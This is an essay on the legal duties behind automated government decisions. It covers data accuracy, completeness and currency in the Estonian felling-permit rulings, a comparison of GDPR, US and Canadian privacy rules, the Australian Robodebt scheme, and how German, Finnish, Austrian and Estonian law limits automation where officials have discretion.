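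The Act would not have covered the Päraküla permits even if it had applied at the time. Felling permits are not among the listed uses, and the Act's definition of artificial intelligence excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The Act also requires less of the authority on data than the Estonian Court does. A deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative only to the extent that it controls them. An authority that reads someone else's register could argue that it does not control the data. But it could not rely on the Act to avoid stricter national law, because article 26 leaves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law unchanged.

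### Answering for another authority's register

That limit in the AI Act points to the hardest objection to the Estonian rule. It seems unreasonable to make an authority guarantee data that it didn't collect, isn't allowed to change and is legally required to use.

The Netherlands has built much of its administration on such data. Its base registers hold official records on subjects such as people, addresses, buildings, vehicles and incomes, and public bodies must normally use those records instead of asking citizens again. Marlies van Eck's 2018 dissertation, *Geautomatiseerde ketenbesluiten & rechtsbescherming*, examines the resulting automated chain decisions, in which one authority's decision or record becomes an input for the next authority's decision. The citizen may need to object to the first decision within weeks, long before its effect on a later one becomes visible. If the citizen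 challenges the later decision, the authority that issued it may answer that it only used the official data.

In *De digitale kooi* ("The Digital Cage", 2018), Arjan Widlak and Rik Peeters describe what happens when a municipality removes someone from the population register because it can no longer find them at their registered address. Other organisations act on the change automatically, and a clerk who can see that something is wrong may be unable to override it. In later work, Widlak and Peeters distinguish the burden of getting an error corrected from the burden of undoing its consequences. A municipality can restore an address in a few minutes, but the person may need months to get each of the other organisations to restore a benefit or cancel a fine.

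Mr Romet, the applicant in the European Court of Human Rights case *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), reported his driving licence stolen in 1995, but the authorities did not invalidate it until 1997. Meanwhile, others used it to register 1,737 vehicles in his name. He received tax demands and fines for cars he had never owned, and lost welfare benefits because he appeared to own so many. The court found that the Netherlands had violated his right to private life, because the authorities could have stopped the misuse by invalidating the licence as soon as he reported the theft. It did not need to divide the blame among the Dutch agencies, because the defendant was the state as a whole.

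Estonia divides the work similarly. Each institution maintains the content of its own database, and the agency that runs the common exchange system neither handles nor has access to that content. Users get access by agreement with the institution that holds the data. The chain from data to decision is longer at EU level. Hofmann, Mir and Schneider point out in *Digital Administration* that the data may come from EU bodies, national authorities and private companies, and that doubts about the data's accuracy make it harder to hold anyone accountable for the resulting decision. They want supervision to extend to information that authorities import from private sources.

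The Päraküla judgment did not test the objection, because the missing rule was in the Board's own system. A second Estonian ruling comes closer to testing it. The Supreme Court's press release, *Riik peab kaitsealuse liigi elupaiga leiust maaomanikke teavitama* (2023), describes the judgment of 4 December 2023 in case 3-21-552. In 2019 the Environmental Board entered a goshawk habitat in the environmental register without telling the landowner. In 2020 the owner applied to clear-cut part of the property. An official telephoned to say that there was a habitat and the Board would therefore refuse, which it did the next day.

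The Court held that one day was too little time for the owner to prepare considered objections, especially since the owner had not known about the habitat. Because the Board had observed the birds and registered the habitat without the owner's knowledge, the owner could hardly produce evidence afterwards about what had happened on the land in earlier years. Earlier notice might have avoided the dispute about whether and when goshawks had used the supposed nest trees. The state must therefore tell landowners when it registers a protected habitat on their land, and the Court suggested doing this by automatic e-mail. The Court nevertheless let the refusal stand because it found that a proper hearing would not have changed it.

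Here the Board both kept and used the register, so it could not blame anyone else for the entry. A passage in the judgment may help with the harder case, where the keeper and the user are different. The private forest owners' association, Eesti Erametsaliit, cites it in *Pöördumine seoses Keskkonnaameti tegevusega* (2024), a petition to the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether authorities respect fundamental rights. According to the petition, the Board may not rely on register data if it knew that they were wrong, or would presumably have discovered this in a correct procedure. This is an interested party's paraphrase, but the standard makes sense, because it would let an authority start from the register as long as it investigated when it had reason to doubt an entry.

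The petition also shows why a register entry may be unreliable. The association complains that the Board registered two eagle-owl habitats in 2023 based on where people had heard the birds, although the approved conservation plan required a nest and nobody had found one. If that is right, the register recorded the Board's estimate of where owls live, made with a method still in draft, and software reading the entry would treat that estimate as a fact.

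### Responsibility to the citizen and fault between authorities

The best reply to the objection is that the deploying authority's duty to the citizen is separate from the question of which authority is responsible for the bad data. The deploying authority answers to the citizen for the lawfulness of its decision, and it must correct an unlawful one even if the error began in another office. Similarly, a shop may have to replace a faulty kettle even if the manufacturer caused the fault. Between the authorities, the keeper of the register answers for a bad entry, and the deploying authority can demand a correction or report the keeper to the body that supervises it. Fault may matter again in deciding whether the citizen also receives damages.

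In an Estonian weapons-permit dispute, for example, the applicant did not have to bear the consequences of the police portal's design, whether or not the authority was at fault. The Court in that dispute, discussed in Riigikohus' *Riigi iseteeninduskeskkonnad peavad vastama seaduse nõuetele* (2025), excused the late application, although according to Pilving the majority did not consider the portal's structure unlawful.

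The separation also removes much of the apparent unfairness to the deploying authority. The authority cannot edit another body's register, but it can stop a case, ask the person concerned, look for other evidence and report a suspected error. Under Dutch law, public bodies that doubt the accuracy of an official entry in the population register must report it to the municipality, and they then no longer have to use the entry. They also don't have to use an entry if the municipality has marked it as under investigation or if using it would prevent them from doing their job properly. The duty to use the register is therefore closer to a strong presumption than to an absolute rule. The register's keeper may have to investigate too. Riigikohus (2025), the website of the Estonian Supreme Court, reports a ruling that a municipality may check whether residence data in the population register are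 correct, and that such a check does not restrict anyone's freedom to choose where to live.

Sometimes, though, the law makes the entry itself the relevant fact, not just evidence of it. If a statute bases a benefit on the income assessed by the tax office, the benefits office cannot substitute its own figure, and it has applied the law correctly even if the person earned less. The citizen then has to challenge the tax assessment, and the benefits office can do little more than tell them so clearly and recalculate when the assessment changes. Van Eck's concern about deadlines is most serious in these cases, and the benefits office's responsibility for the final decision helps the citizen least. A legislature could help by having later decisions reopened automatically whenever the assessment behind them changes.

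Holding an authority responsible afterwards is also of limited use when nobody can reverse the decision. An office can recalculate a benefit and pay the arrears, but it cannot restore the felled orchid habitat at Nabala-Tuhala. In such cases the authorities have to find the error before the decision, and the landowner is often the person best placed to notice it. Madise (2024), in *Maaomaniku teavitamine tema maal tehtavast looduse inventuurist*, a letter from the Chancellor of Justice to the Environmental Board about nature surveys on private land, notes that the Board had considered notifying owners too burdensome and had used its website and local newspapers instead. Madise answered that uninformed owners send inquiries later, which may create even more work for the Board. For the registration of habitats, at least, the automatic e-mail that the Court suggested would remove most of that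 burden.

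## What accurate, complete and current data means

Riigikohus, in its summary of the Päraküla judgment, requires data that are *õiged*, *täielikud* and *ajakohased* (correct, complete and up to date). These are three separate requirements, and an authority has to do something different to meet each. The Government of Canada's *Guidance on Data Quality* (2024) also lists accuracy, completeness and timeliness as separate dimensions, alongside six others.

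### One claim refused four ways

Suppose a law pays a housing supplement to anyone whose countable income in the month of the claim is below €1,200. Countable income means earnings minus any maintenance the person pays for a child who lives elsewhere. A woman claims in September. She earned €1,300 that month and paid €200 in maintenance, so her countable income is €1,100 and the law entitles her to the supplement.

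| What goes wrong | Earnings used | Maintenance deducted | Countable income | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | €1,300 | €200 | €1,100 | Grant |
| Accuracy | €1,500 | €200 | €1,300 | Refuse |
| Currency | €1,600 | €200 | €1,400 | Refuse |
| Completeness | €1,300 | none | €1,300 | Refuse |
| A missing rule | €1,300 | none | €1,300 | Refuse |

In the accuracy failure, her employer mistyped the September figure. In the currency failure, the register still shows her earnings for August, when she worked longer hours. That figure is correct for August, but the law requires the one for September. In the completeness failure, her earnings are correct, but no register connected to the system records maintenance payments, and the claim form has no question about them. In the last row, the payments are on file, but nobody has programmed the system to deduct them.

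A letter saying that her income is too high would look much the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Depending on the case, somebody must correct an entry, fetch a newer one, find a source for a missing fact, or change the program.

The data a decision needs are not always the newest. If the woman challenges the refusal in December, the office still needs her September earnings, and a register that overwrites old figures with new ones would make the correct decision harder to reach. A slow update can also make a register incomplete. The orchid habitat at Nabala-Tuhala reached the Estonian register more than a year after someone saw it, so it was missing on the day of the felling. Some errors begin outside the register. Riigikontroll found incorrect information in the felling notices for the same reserve, which forest owners submit themselves.

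### Complete data and complete rules

The missing rule in the table isn't a data failure, and the Estonian Court treated it as a separate requirement. In slides on the case, Pilving distinguishes the two less carefully, writing that the failure to consider the area's specific requirements made "the system incomplete". That could refer to the missing green-network rule, the missing facts about the forest, or both.

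A later audit, Riigikontroll's *Auditi „Loodusväärtuste kaitse ja raied kaitstavates metsades“ järeltegevused* (2025), shows why the distinction matters. It examined felling in areas that the state had chosen to compensate for damage from building the Rail Baltic railway. It concluded that the Environmental Board's working arrangements still allowed felling in places the Board knew had high natural value, even though it had the information needed to prevent harm. More data would not have helped, because nothing in the procedure made the Board use the data it had.

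Programs can leave out legal rules because some provisions are hard to code and because, as Huggins adds in *Addressing Disconnection*, an article on Australian law, programmers tend to lack legal training. Coded rules can also go out of date. Huggins cites figures showing that the Australian parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month between 2013 and 2017, so a program that matched the Act in January could be applying repealed law by March.

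An authority therefore has to test accuracy and completeness in different ways. It can test accuracy by comparing a sample of entries with reality, but this won't reveal missing facts, because a sample contains only what somebody recorded. To test completeness, it has to start from the statute, list every fact that the law makes relevant and check where the system gets each one. Comparing that list with the program also reveals facts that the system stores but never uses.

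### The legal standards, word for word

Other legal systems adopted written duties of data quality long before the Päraküla judgment. In the EU, article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR contains an accuracy principle. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 regulates the records that federal agencies use to make decisions about individuals (5 U.S.C. 552a(e)(5)). Canada has a general rule in section 6(2) of its *Privacy Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 1985) and a special rule for automated systems in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments. The government amended that directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, and the table gives the earlier wording.

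| Rule | Accuracy | Completeness | Currency | How strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, article 5(1)(d) | "accurate" | not mentioned | "where necessary, kept up to date" | "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data |
| US Privacy Act, (e)(5) | "accuracy" | "completeness" | "timeliness" | "as is reasonably necessary to assure fairness" |
| Canada's Privacy Act, section 6(2) | "accurate" | "complete" | "up-to-date" | "all reasonable steps"; "as possible" |
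| Canadian directive, 6.3.3 (before June 2025) | "accurate" | only through the Privacy Act | "up-to-date" | "validating" the data |
| Estonian Supreme Court, 3-21-979 | *õiged* | *täielikud* | *ajakohased* | *peab tagama* ("must ensure") |

They differ most on completeness. The GDPR's accuracy principle omits it, although article 16 gives people a right to have incomplete data completed and article 5(1)(c) requires data to be adequate for their purpose. Article 5(1)(c) also limits data to what is necessary, so an authority cannot aim for completeness by collecting everything it can find. Completeness is compatible with this limit if it means having every fact that the law makes relevant to the decision, and no more.

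The GDPR also ties accuracy to purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's wrong answers in an examination are not inaccurate data, because the script is meant to record what the candidate knew. British law defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", a definition quoted in Digital Health and Care Wales' *Meeting the Requirements Data Accuracy*. The word "misleading" means that some incomplete data also count as inaccurate. For example, a correct figure for a person's annual income can mislead an office that treats it as evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight.

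The GDPR and the two Privacy Acts cover only information about people, while the Canadian directive and the Estonian holding cover any data the system uses. An orchid's location is not normally personal data, so the GDPR would not have required anyone to record the Nabala-Tuhala habitat sooner. The American Act is narrower still, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Privacy Act of 1974* (1974) defines an "individual" as a citizen or lawful permanent resident, which leaves out most visa applicants. But it also defines "maintain" to include "use", so an agency can't easily avoid the duty by arguing it only consulted a record.

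### A result or reasonable steps?

The GDPR seems to demand both a result and an effort. Data "shall be" accurate, and the controller must take every reasonable step to remove data that are not. The second requirement would be unnecessary if lawmakers had expected data always to be accurate. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, write that European regulators rarely expect perfect compliance. They also describe the GDPR as moving away from the argument, popular with advocates of big data, that a large enough dataset makes up for inaccurate entries. That argument has some force in statistics, where errors can cancel out, but it does not help a claimant whose own entry is wrong.

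American law requires only reasonable care. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Agency Requirements*, a commentary on the Act, says that agencies need not keep perfect records, and the cases it collects show how lenient this standard can be. In *Jones v. Treasury*, a court found it reasonable for an agency to keep an unsubstantiated allegation of sexual misconduct against one of its agents, passed on by state and local authorities, without investigating it. On the view taken in *Hass v. Air Force*, a faithful copy of a false statement is an accurate record. The judge accepted that the agency might have relied on incorrect information, but found no violation because there was no evidence that it had *recorded* the information inaccurately.

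In *Holz v. Westphal* (2002), by contrast, the judge required an agency to remove a person's name from an investigation report. The words "Negligent Homicide" appeared next to the name without explanation, though no court had ever found the person guilty. Some agencies have avoided such disputes by exempting their files from the accuracy provision. The Bureau of Prisons exempted its central inmate records in 2002, after an appeal court noted in 1992 that it had not exempted its files. In a 2011 case, another appeal court remarked that the Bureau's exemption "frees it from an obligation to keep accurate inmate files".

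Canada's section 6(2) sets a higher target, since information must be as accurate, current and complete *as possible*, but it still only requires the institution to try to meet that target. The directive is more specific about this effort. A senior official must validate the data and, before launch, develop a process for testing them for unintended bias.

The Estonian wording contains no such qualification. Read literally, it means an authority has failed as soon as one entry is wrong, and no large register could meet that standard. But the Estonian holding is about whether a decision is lawful, while the American, Canadian and EU provisions regulate how an authority handles information. Breaking those provisions may lead to a corrected record, a fine or damages (in America, only if the agency acted intentionally or wilfully). The woman with a countable income of €1,100 has a right to her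 supplement, and the refusal is wrong under the housing law even if the office took every reasonable step.

Under the Estonian rule, an authority can therefore meet a reasonable-steps standard and still have to reverse its decision, even if nobody was at fault. The Court has not yet decided whether bad data make a decision unlawful when good data would have led to the same result. It probably would not find such a decision unlawful, given that it upheld the refusal in the goshawk case because a proper hearing would have changed nothing.

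### Six fields, each 99 percent correct

A register that is right 99 percent of the time sounds reliable. Most decisions need more than one fact, however. Suppose a system reads six fields, each correct in 99 percent of cases, and the errors are independent of one another. The chance that all six are correct is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941

or about 94.1 percent. In 100,000 decisions, roughly 5,900 would rest on at least one wrong field. Nearly all of those would contain exactly one error, and only about 150 would contain two or more. For 99 percent of decisions to rest on wholly correct data, each field would have to be right about 99.83 percent of the time, which means one error in roughly 600 entries instead of one in 100.

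Independence means that an error in one field makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Real errors often cluster, however. Someone who has moved abroad may have an outdated address, employer and household, and if a system has matched a claimant with another person's file, all six fields may be wrong. Clustering reduces the number of affected decisions, because the same errors fall on fewer people. The true number must lie between 1,000 decisions in 100,000, if the six fields are always wrong together, and 6,000, if no file ever contains more than one error. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the upper limit.

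Those 1,000 people would be much worse off than the average suggests, though, because their files are wrong throughout and they would probably meet the same errors at the next office that uses the register.

A wrong field doesn't always change the outcome. If the income limit is €1,200 and the register shows €900 instead of €950, the claimant qualifies either way. A misspelt street name may not affect the decision at all. If one error in five affected the result, the chance that a given field contained an error that mattered would fall to 0.2 percent, and about 1,200 decisions in 100,000 would be wrong, assuming that errors never cancel out. The share of errors that matter depends heavily on the rule. A benefit that stops completely at a limit is affected only by errors near that limit, but one that shrinks with every extra euro of income changes with almost any error in the income field,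 though often by little.

The calculation also covers only the fields the system reads. If the law makes a seventh fact relevant but the system has no field for it, the decision can be wrong even when every entry is correct.

### Robodebt

That is what happened in Australia, in a debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. People on unemployment benefit there report their earnings each fortnight, and earnings above a threshold reduce that fortnight's payment. The Department of Human Services also obtained annual income figures from the tax office, which got them from employers. From 2016, its software compared these figures with the reported earnings. If they didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

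Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and then spent 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. The annual total is A$26,000. Averaging turns this into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person truthfully reported earning nothing. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, the software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each benefit fortnight, and so a debt of A$5,850, even though the person owes nothing.

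The tax office's figure was accurate and for the right year, but it was incomplete. The law made each fortnight's income relevant, and a yearly total of A$26,000 can come from many different patterns of work. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount all year, but goes wrong for casual workers, students and people who move between jobs and benefits. These groups make up much of an unemployment office's clientele.

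The social security legislation also did not allow the department to treat an average as proof of what someone had earned in a fortnight. A program that stopped when fortnightly figures were missing would have been slow but lawful. Instead, the department invented the missing figures by averaging, and the rest of the calculation processed them like any others.

Officials had compared the same kinds of record for years, and had sometimes used averages themselves. But they had selected and investigated about 20,000 cases a year, often by asking employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, the department started as many as 20,000 cases a *week* and left the investigation to the recipients, who had to log in to a website and find payslips that could be more than five years old. If they did not respond, the averaged figure stood. The department added a 10 percent penalty to many debts, took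 money out of tax refunds and passed some cases to private debt collectors.

In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the scheme continued for everyone else until a test case in the Federal Court ended it. In that case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government consented on 27 November 2019 to orders declaring that the averaged income could not have satisfied a decision-maker that Deanna Amato owed the debt. The penalty also had no legal basis.

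In May 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts. A class action was already under way. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement that added A$112 million in compensation. He found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. Holmes heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the authorities pursued them for debts. The report's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for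 automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's report as evidence of the harm automation can do "in the absence of adequate legal control". That description fits the department's internal controls better than it fits the law. Since 2014, Australian privacy law had required agencies to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information they used was accurate, up to date, complete and relevant. This duty did not stop the scheme. The government finally had to concede on the stricter question of whether the evidence could establish a debt at all, to which the department's efforts to keep good records were irrelevant.

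Some of the people affected appealed against the 2021 settlement, relying on what the Royal Commission had uncovered. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle the appeal, on top of the earlier A$112 million and the refunds. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, in the guide revised that year, says that automation is not appropriate where it would compromise accuracy. The Ombudsman also tells agencies to have a way to measure how many people an error has affected, and to correct it without waiting for complaints.

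## Discretion, open legal terms and unusual cases

Some statutes do not settle the result even when the authority has every fact, unlike in the Robodebt scheme, where the statute was clear but the facts were missing. For example, a law may let a tax office waive the interest on a late payment. Even an accurate and complete register cannot settle whether to do so, because the law leaves the choice to the office. Step 3 of the argument for a human decision, that a system cannot meet the legal requirements in some cases, depends here on the need for legal judgment, not on the quality of the data.

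Offices usually write guidelines to make such choices manageable. This office might waive the interest if the payment came no more than 14 days late and the taxpayer had paid on time for the previous three years. A program can apply that guideline instantly, but it would refuse a waiver to a woman who had never missed a deadline before and paid 40 days late because she was in hospital. The law would allow a waiver in her case, and most officials would probably grant one.

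Lawmakers can deal with this in three ways. If they ban automation wherever there is discretion, an official decides the woman's case but must also decide every routine one. If they allow automation in typical cases only, the program handles the routine requests and an official handles hers. If they allow automation of any decision and add safeguards, the program refuses her request and she has to find out how to object. Limiting automation to typical cases looks best, as long as the program can detect that hers isn't typical.

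Officials faced this problem before computers. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the Board of Trade had a power to subsidise new equipment and a policy of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords accepted the policy, provided that the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The Board had listened to the company and could still refuse. The £25 limit is easy to automate, and a program could apply it without error. But the program would process thousands of cylinders without flagging their unusual total cost, and it would be hard to automate the willingness to listen that the Lords required.

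### The German ban on automated discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is rarer than discretion. It gives the authority the last word on how an open legal term applies, as when examiners mark a script, and courts check only for certain kinds of error. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report that commentators read the section as limiting automation to situations that computers can manage easily and courts can review in full.

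The better reason for drawing the line at discretion is that judges review discretionary choices with restraint, so if a program makes the choice, nobody ever weighs the person's circumstances. When a program applies an open legal term that courts review in full, a judge can at least weigh those circumstances later, if somebody sues in time.

The line is a poor test, though, of what is difficult for computers. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". Under German law, an authority deciding whether such an interest exists has no discretion, because the term has one correct application and a court can check it. But no register contains the answer. Some scholars therefore want to extend the ban to difficult open terms, but the legislative history does not support them.

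Discretion, on the other hand, can be simple. Sometimes the circumstances leave only one lawful outcome, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero, and automation may then be lawful. Internal guidelines that tie the authority to a fixed practice are a borderline case. Somebody must still establish that only one outcome is lawful or that the guideline suits the case, and both are in doubt for the woman in hospital.

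The requirement of a legal provision may protect people more than the ban does, because the legislature, rather than the authority, then decides which procedures are suitable for automation. Estonia's Environmental Board believed it had nothing to check where a plan did not specifically prohibit felling, so it would probably not have noticed that a rule about discretion applied to it. If parliament had been asked to authorise automatic felling permits, it could have noticed, because somebody would have had to explain what the Board decides.

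Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find only a few fully automated decisions in German practice, such as broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration, which they attribute partly to the restrictive law. Software that only advises officials faces few legal barriers and has spread much further. A strict ban can therefore lead officials to sign decisions that a program has in substance made.

The ban is also not absolute, because more specific statutes override the federal Act. A later law could therefore permit the automation of a discretionary decision, so section 35a serves mainly as a warning to legislators. Seven of the German states have copied it word for word. An authority that automates a decision without permission acts unlawfully, but scholars regard the fault as procedural, and a court may overlook it if it plainly made no difference to the result. If the decision required discretion,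 it also has a substantive defect, because nobody exercised that discretion, and it may be void.

German scholars also exclude some decisions from full automation however much discretion the authority has. These are decisions in which third parties must take part or other authorities must give an opinion, and planning decisions, which balance many interests. The Estonian Supreme Court required the Board to announce certain felling notices to the public before registering them. Under the German view, registering those notices would be unsuitable for full automation even if the law on the green network consisted entirely of precise rules.

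### Typical cases only

German tax law uses a different test. Under section 155(4) of the Tax Code, the tax office may fully automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The same kind of decision can therefore be automated for one taxpayer but not another. The code of social procedure has a similar condition.

A case can reach a German tax official in three ways. A risk management system may select it, using criteria that the tax office keeps confidential so that people can't tailor their returns to them. It may be chosen in a random check. Or the taxpayer may fill in a section of the return for information that they think needs an official's attention. This section would help the woman in hospital, because she wouldn't have to prove that her case is unusual before an official reads about it.

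General administrative procedure has a weaker version of this. The third sentence of section 24(1) requires an authority that uses automated decisions to consider facts a party has stated that matter to the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not establish. Parliament added the sentence in the same reform as section 35a. The sentence doesn't specify how a party should state those facts, which Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer attribute to the great variety of procedures outside taxation. An authority whose online form has only tick boxes would probably breach the duty in some cases without finding out.

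Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider the tax wording more adaptable than section 35a because its scope can grow with the technology. If software becomes able to handle hospital stays, a hospital stay is no longer a reason to involve an official. The Estonian Court's reference to what the available technology can do has the same effect. Under section 35a, an official must make discretionary decisions however good the software becomes, unless the legislature changes the rule.

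Finland has had a general rule for typical cases since May 2023. Section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority decide a matter automatically if it contains nothing that the authority has identified in advance as requiring case-by-case consideration. The decision must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance, based on the law, which excludes systems that derive their own rules from past cases. Under section 53f, a private person must normally be able to request a correction of the decision free of charge, unless the authority granted what the person had asked for.

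The Finnish test doesn't mention discretion. An authority with a power to choose can still automate the decision if it can say beforehand how it will choose, but not if applying the provision takes individual thought, however precise the wording looks. This test follows the real difficulty more closely than the German ban does. The section also usefully lets an official assess the circumstances that need consideration and leave the rest to the system, though the decision still counts as automatic under the Finnish Act. In the green network, an ecologist at the Board could judge whether the habitats would stay connected, and the program could then check ownership, felling age and the other conditions and register the notice.

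The weak point is the advance assessment, because the authority makes it. The Environmental Board would presumably have written that a felling notice in the green network required no individual consideration unless the plan restricted felling. Finnish law at least requires the authority to document its procedure and adopt it formally, so a court or an ombudsman could object to that sentence before an environmental association had to find ten permits and go to court.

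### Any decision, with safeguards

Article 5(2) of Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 departs from the federal model by omitting the bans on discretion and margins of assessment. Authorities must instead regularly check that their decision algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. They must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means, and publish contact details that people can easily find at any time.

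These safeguards work at different times. A regular check can reveal that a rule gives bad results for a whole group, and the authority can then change the rule, but it will seldom reveal that one taxpayer was in hospital. A hearing can reveal this, but only if she asks for one, and whether it helps depends on if it takes place before or after the automated decision.

Austria is the latest country to adopt a general rule. Until now, section 18(3) of its General Administrative Procedure Act (AVG) has required a human to approve every formal decision. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house, passed an amendment that inserts a new section 18a. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that the amendment lets authorities issue fully automated written decisions, using either fixed rules or artificial intelligence, and sets out fairly precisely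 what such a system must be able to do. The three governing parties, ÖVP, SPÖ and NEOS, voted for it, and the FPÖ and the Greens voted against. As of 24 September the Federal Council, the upper house, had yet to approve it, but commentators regarded its approval as a formality. The amendment takes effect at the end of the day the state publishes it.

APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), a government press release, presents the amendment as the first uniform nationwide legal basis for digital procedures and as a joint product of the federal government, the states and the municipalities. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, named fee notices and general subsidies as examples of what authorities could automate. Fee notices are better suited to automation because a fee usually follows from a tariff, whereas a subsidy scheme may require somebody to judge whether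 a project deserves support.

The opposition parties did not reject digital procedures. They asked for improvements and were concerned above all about decisions made with artificial intelligence, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), parliament's account of the committee stage. That concern has some merit. A lawyer can compare a written rule with the statute and find the cases it leaves out. A learned model returns an answer for every case, including those unlike anything in its training data. It may handle the case of the woman in hospital more sensibly than a 14-day rule would, but the authority cannot identify unforeseen cases by examining the model's rules.

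The amendment also provides for what Austrians call no-stop procedures, in which an authority grants a benefit without an application. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) names family allowance and the tax assessment of employees as the models. These procedures spare people a form, but a form is also where an applicant can mention unusual circumstances. Nobody is worse off without it when the authority grants the full benefit, but if the authority grants too little, the family may not know that a fact was missing.

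### The Estonian bill and its versions

Estonian lawmakers have considered all three approaches in five years. The rule on discretion changed with almost every version.

| Version | Automation where the authority has discretion | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft of 2021 | Not allowed | Gave way to bill 634 SE |
| Bill 634 SE of 2022 | Allowed in typical cases, under written guidelines | Lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term |
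| Draft of October 2025 (section 7¹) | Allowed within set rules, but not when the authority reopens a case or decides a challenge | The bill that reached parliament was stricter |
| Bill 866 SE, before the committee's changes | Only where a special statute provides for it; the same for open legal terms | The committee dropped the part about open legal terms |
| Bill 866 SE, after the committee's changes of 4 June 2026 | Only in the cases and in the manner that a special statute provides | Parliament passed the bill on 17 June 2026 |

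In the explanatory memorandum to the October 2025 draft, the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs wrote that software can exercise discretion if people standardise the considerations beforehand. It gave the example of a system that decides whether to charge interest on a late payment based on the length of the delay, whether the person had been late before and their earlier payment history. The ministry added that officials' decisions may be faulty and lack reasons, and that a good algorithm in the right setting could raise the share of lawful decisions and cut costs. A human would have to check the result if a party wished.

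The University of Tartu law faculty (Tartu Ülikooli õigusteaduskond) rejected this in February 2026. One of the two signatories was Monika Mikiver, who had written with Pilving about algorithms in 2020. In the faculty's view, a person weighing a case has to connect the purpose of the law, the circumstances and the fundamental rights at stake, and decide which circumstance is decisive in that case. Software that applies fixed rules only picks from a list, and software that learns from data calculates a probability. Neither checks whether the result serves the purpose of the law.

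The faculty also answered the point about human error, arguing that the rule of law requires the way of deciding to meet legal requirements, whether or not a particular decision might be wrong. A mistake in an algorithm repeats itself in every similar case, while an official's mistake is normally confined to one case and can be corrected on appeal. The offer of a human check did not persuade the faculty either, because the program would still make the first and decisive choice, and an official would review it only if the person affected knew how to object.

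The ministry is right that a program can apply a settled guideline, often more evenly than twenty officials would. But the faculty is right that applying a guideline is not yet an exercise of discretion, because discretion includes deciding whether the guideline fits. In the interest example, the three facts that the ministry lists cover most taxpayers but not the hospital. The faculty's objection goes too far, however, if it rules out automation even for the taxpayers whom those facts do cover, because an official who follows the guideline and waives interest on a payment three days late does not connect the purpose of the law with fundamental rights either.

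The faculty also objected on constitutional grounds, arguing that the more deeply a measure interferes with rights, the more precise the law authorising it must be. A clause that lets every authority automate every decision within its powers mentions automation but leaves all the real choices to the authorities, and it would treat a reminder letter the same way as the withdrawal of a business licence.

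The bill that came before parliament partly addressed this by requiring a special statute for automation if the legal basis of a decision contained either discretion or an open legal term. The constitutional committee of Estonia's parliament loosened that requirement on 4 June, according to its minutes (Riigikogu, 2026). Illimar Pärnamägi of the justice ministry told the committee that the bill's wording was too narrow. He said open terms always need interpretation, and their mere presence could prevent automation where it would be perfectly feasible. The committee adopted the ministry's wording, which covers discretion only, by six votes to none with one abstention. It then rejected, by six votes to one, a proposal from the Isamaa party to prohibit automation altogether for both discretion and open terms.

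Pärnamägi's argument is sound for many open terms. Statutes contain many words such as "timely" that authorities have long interpreted as a number of days, and requiring a new law for each would prevent much harmless automation. But the final wording has the same gap as section 35a in Germany. An authority may need a special statute before its software can waive five euros of interest, but not before the software decides whether somebody is a "fit and proper person".

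It is unclear whether the felling permits involve discretion or only the application of open legal terms. Pilving described the Board's power in the green network as broad discretion. On that view, a special statute would now have to authorise automatic permits there. However, the duty to check the network rests mostly on open legal terms, such as environmental danger. If those terms settle the outcome, the Board could argue that it has no discretion left and that the general permission is enough. Under the bill as it stood before 4 June, this distinction would have made no difference.

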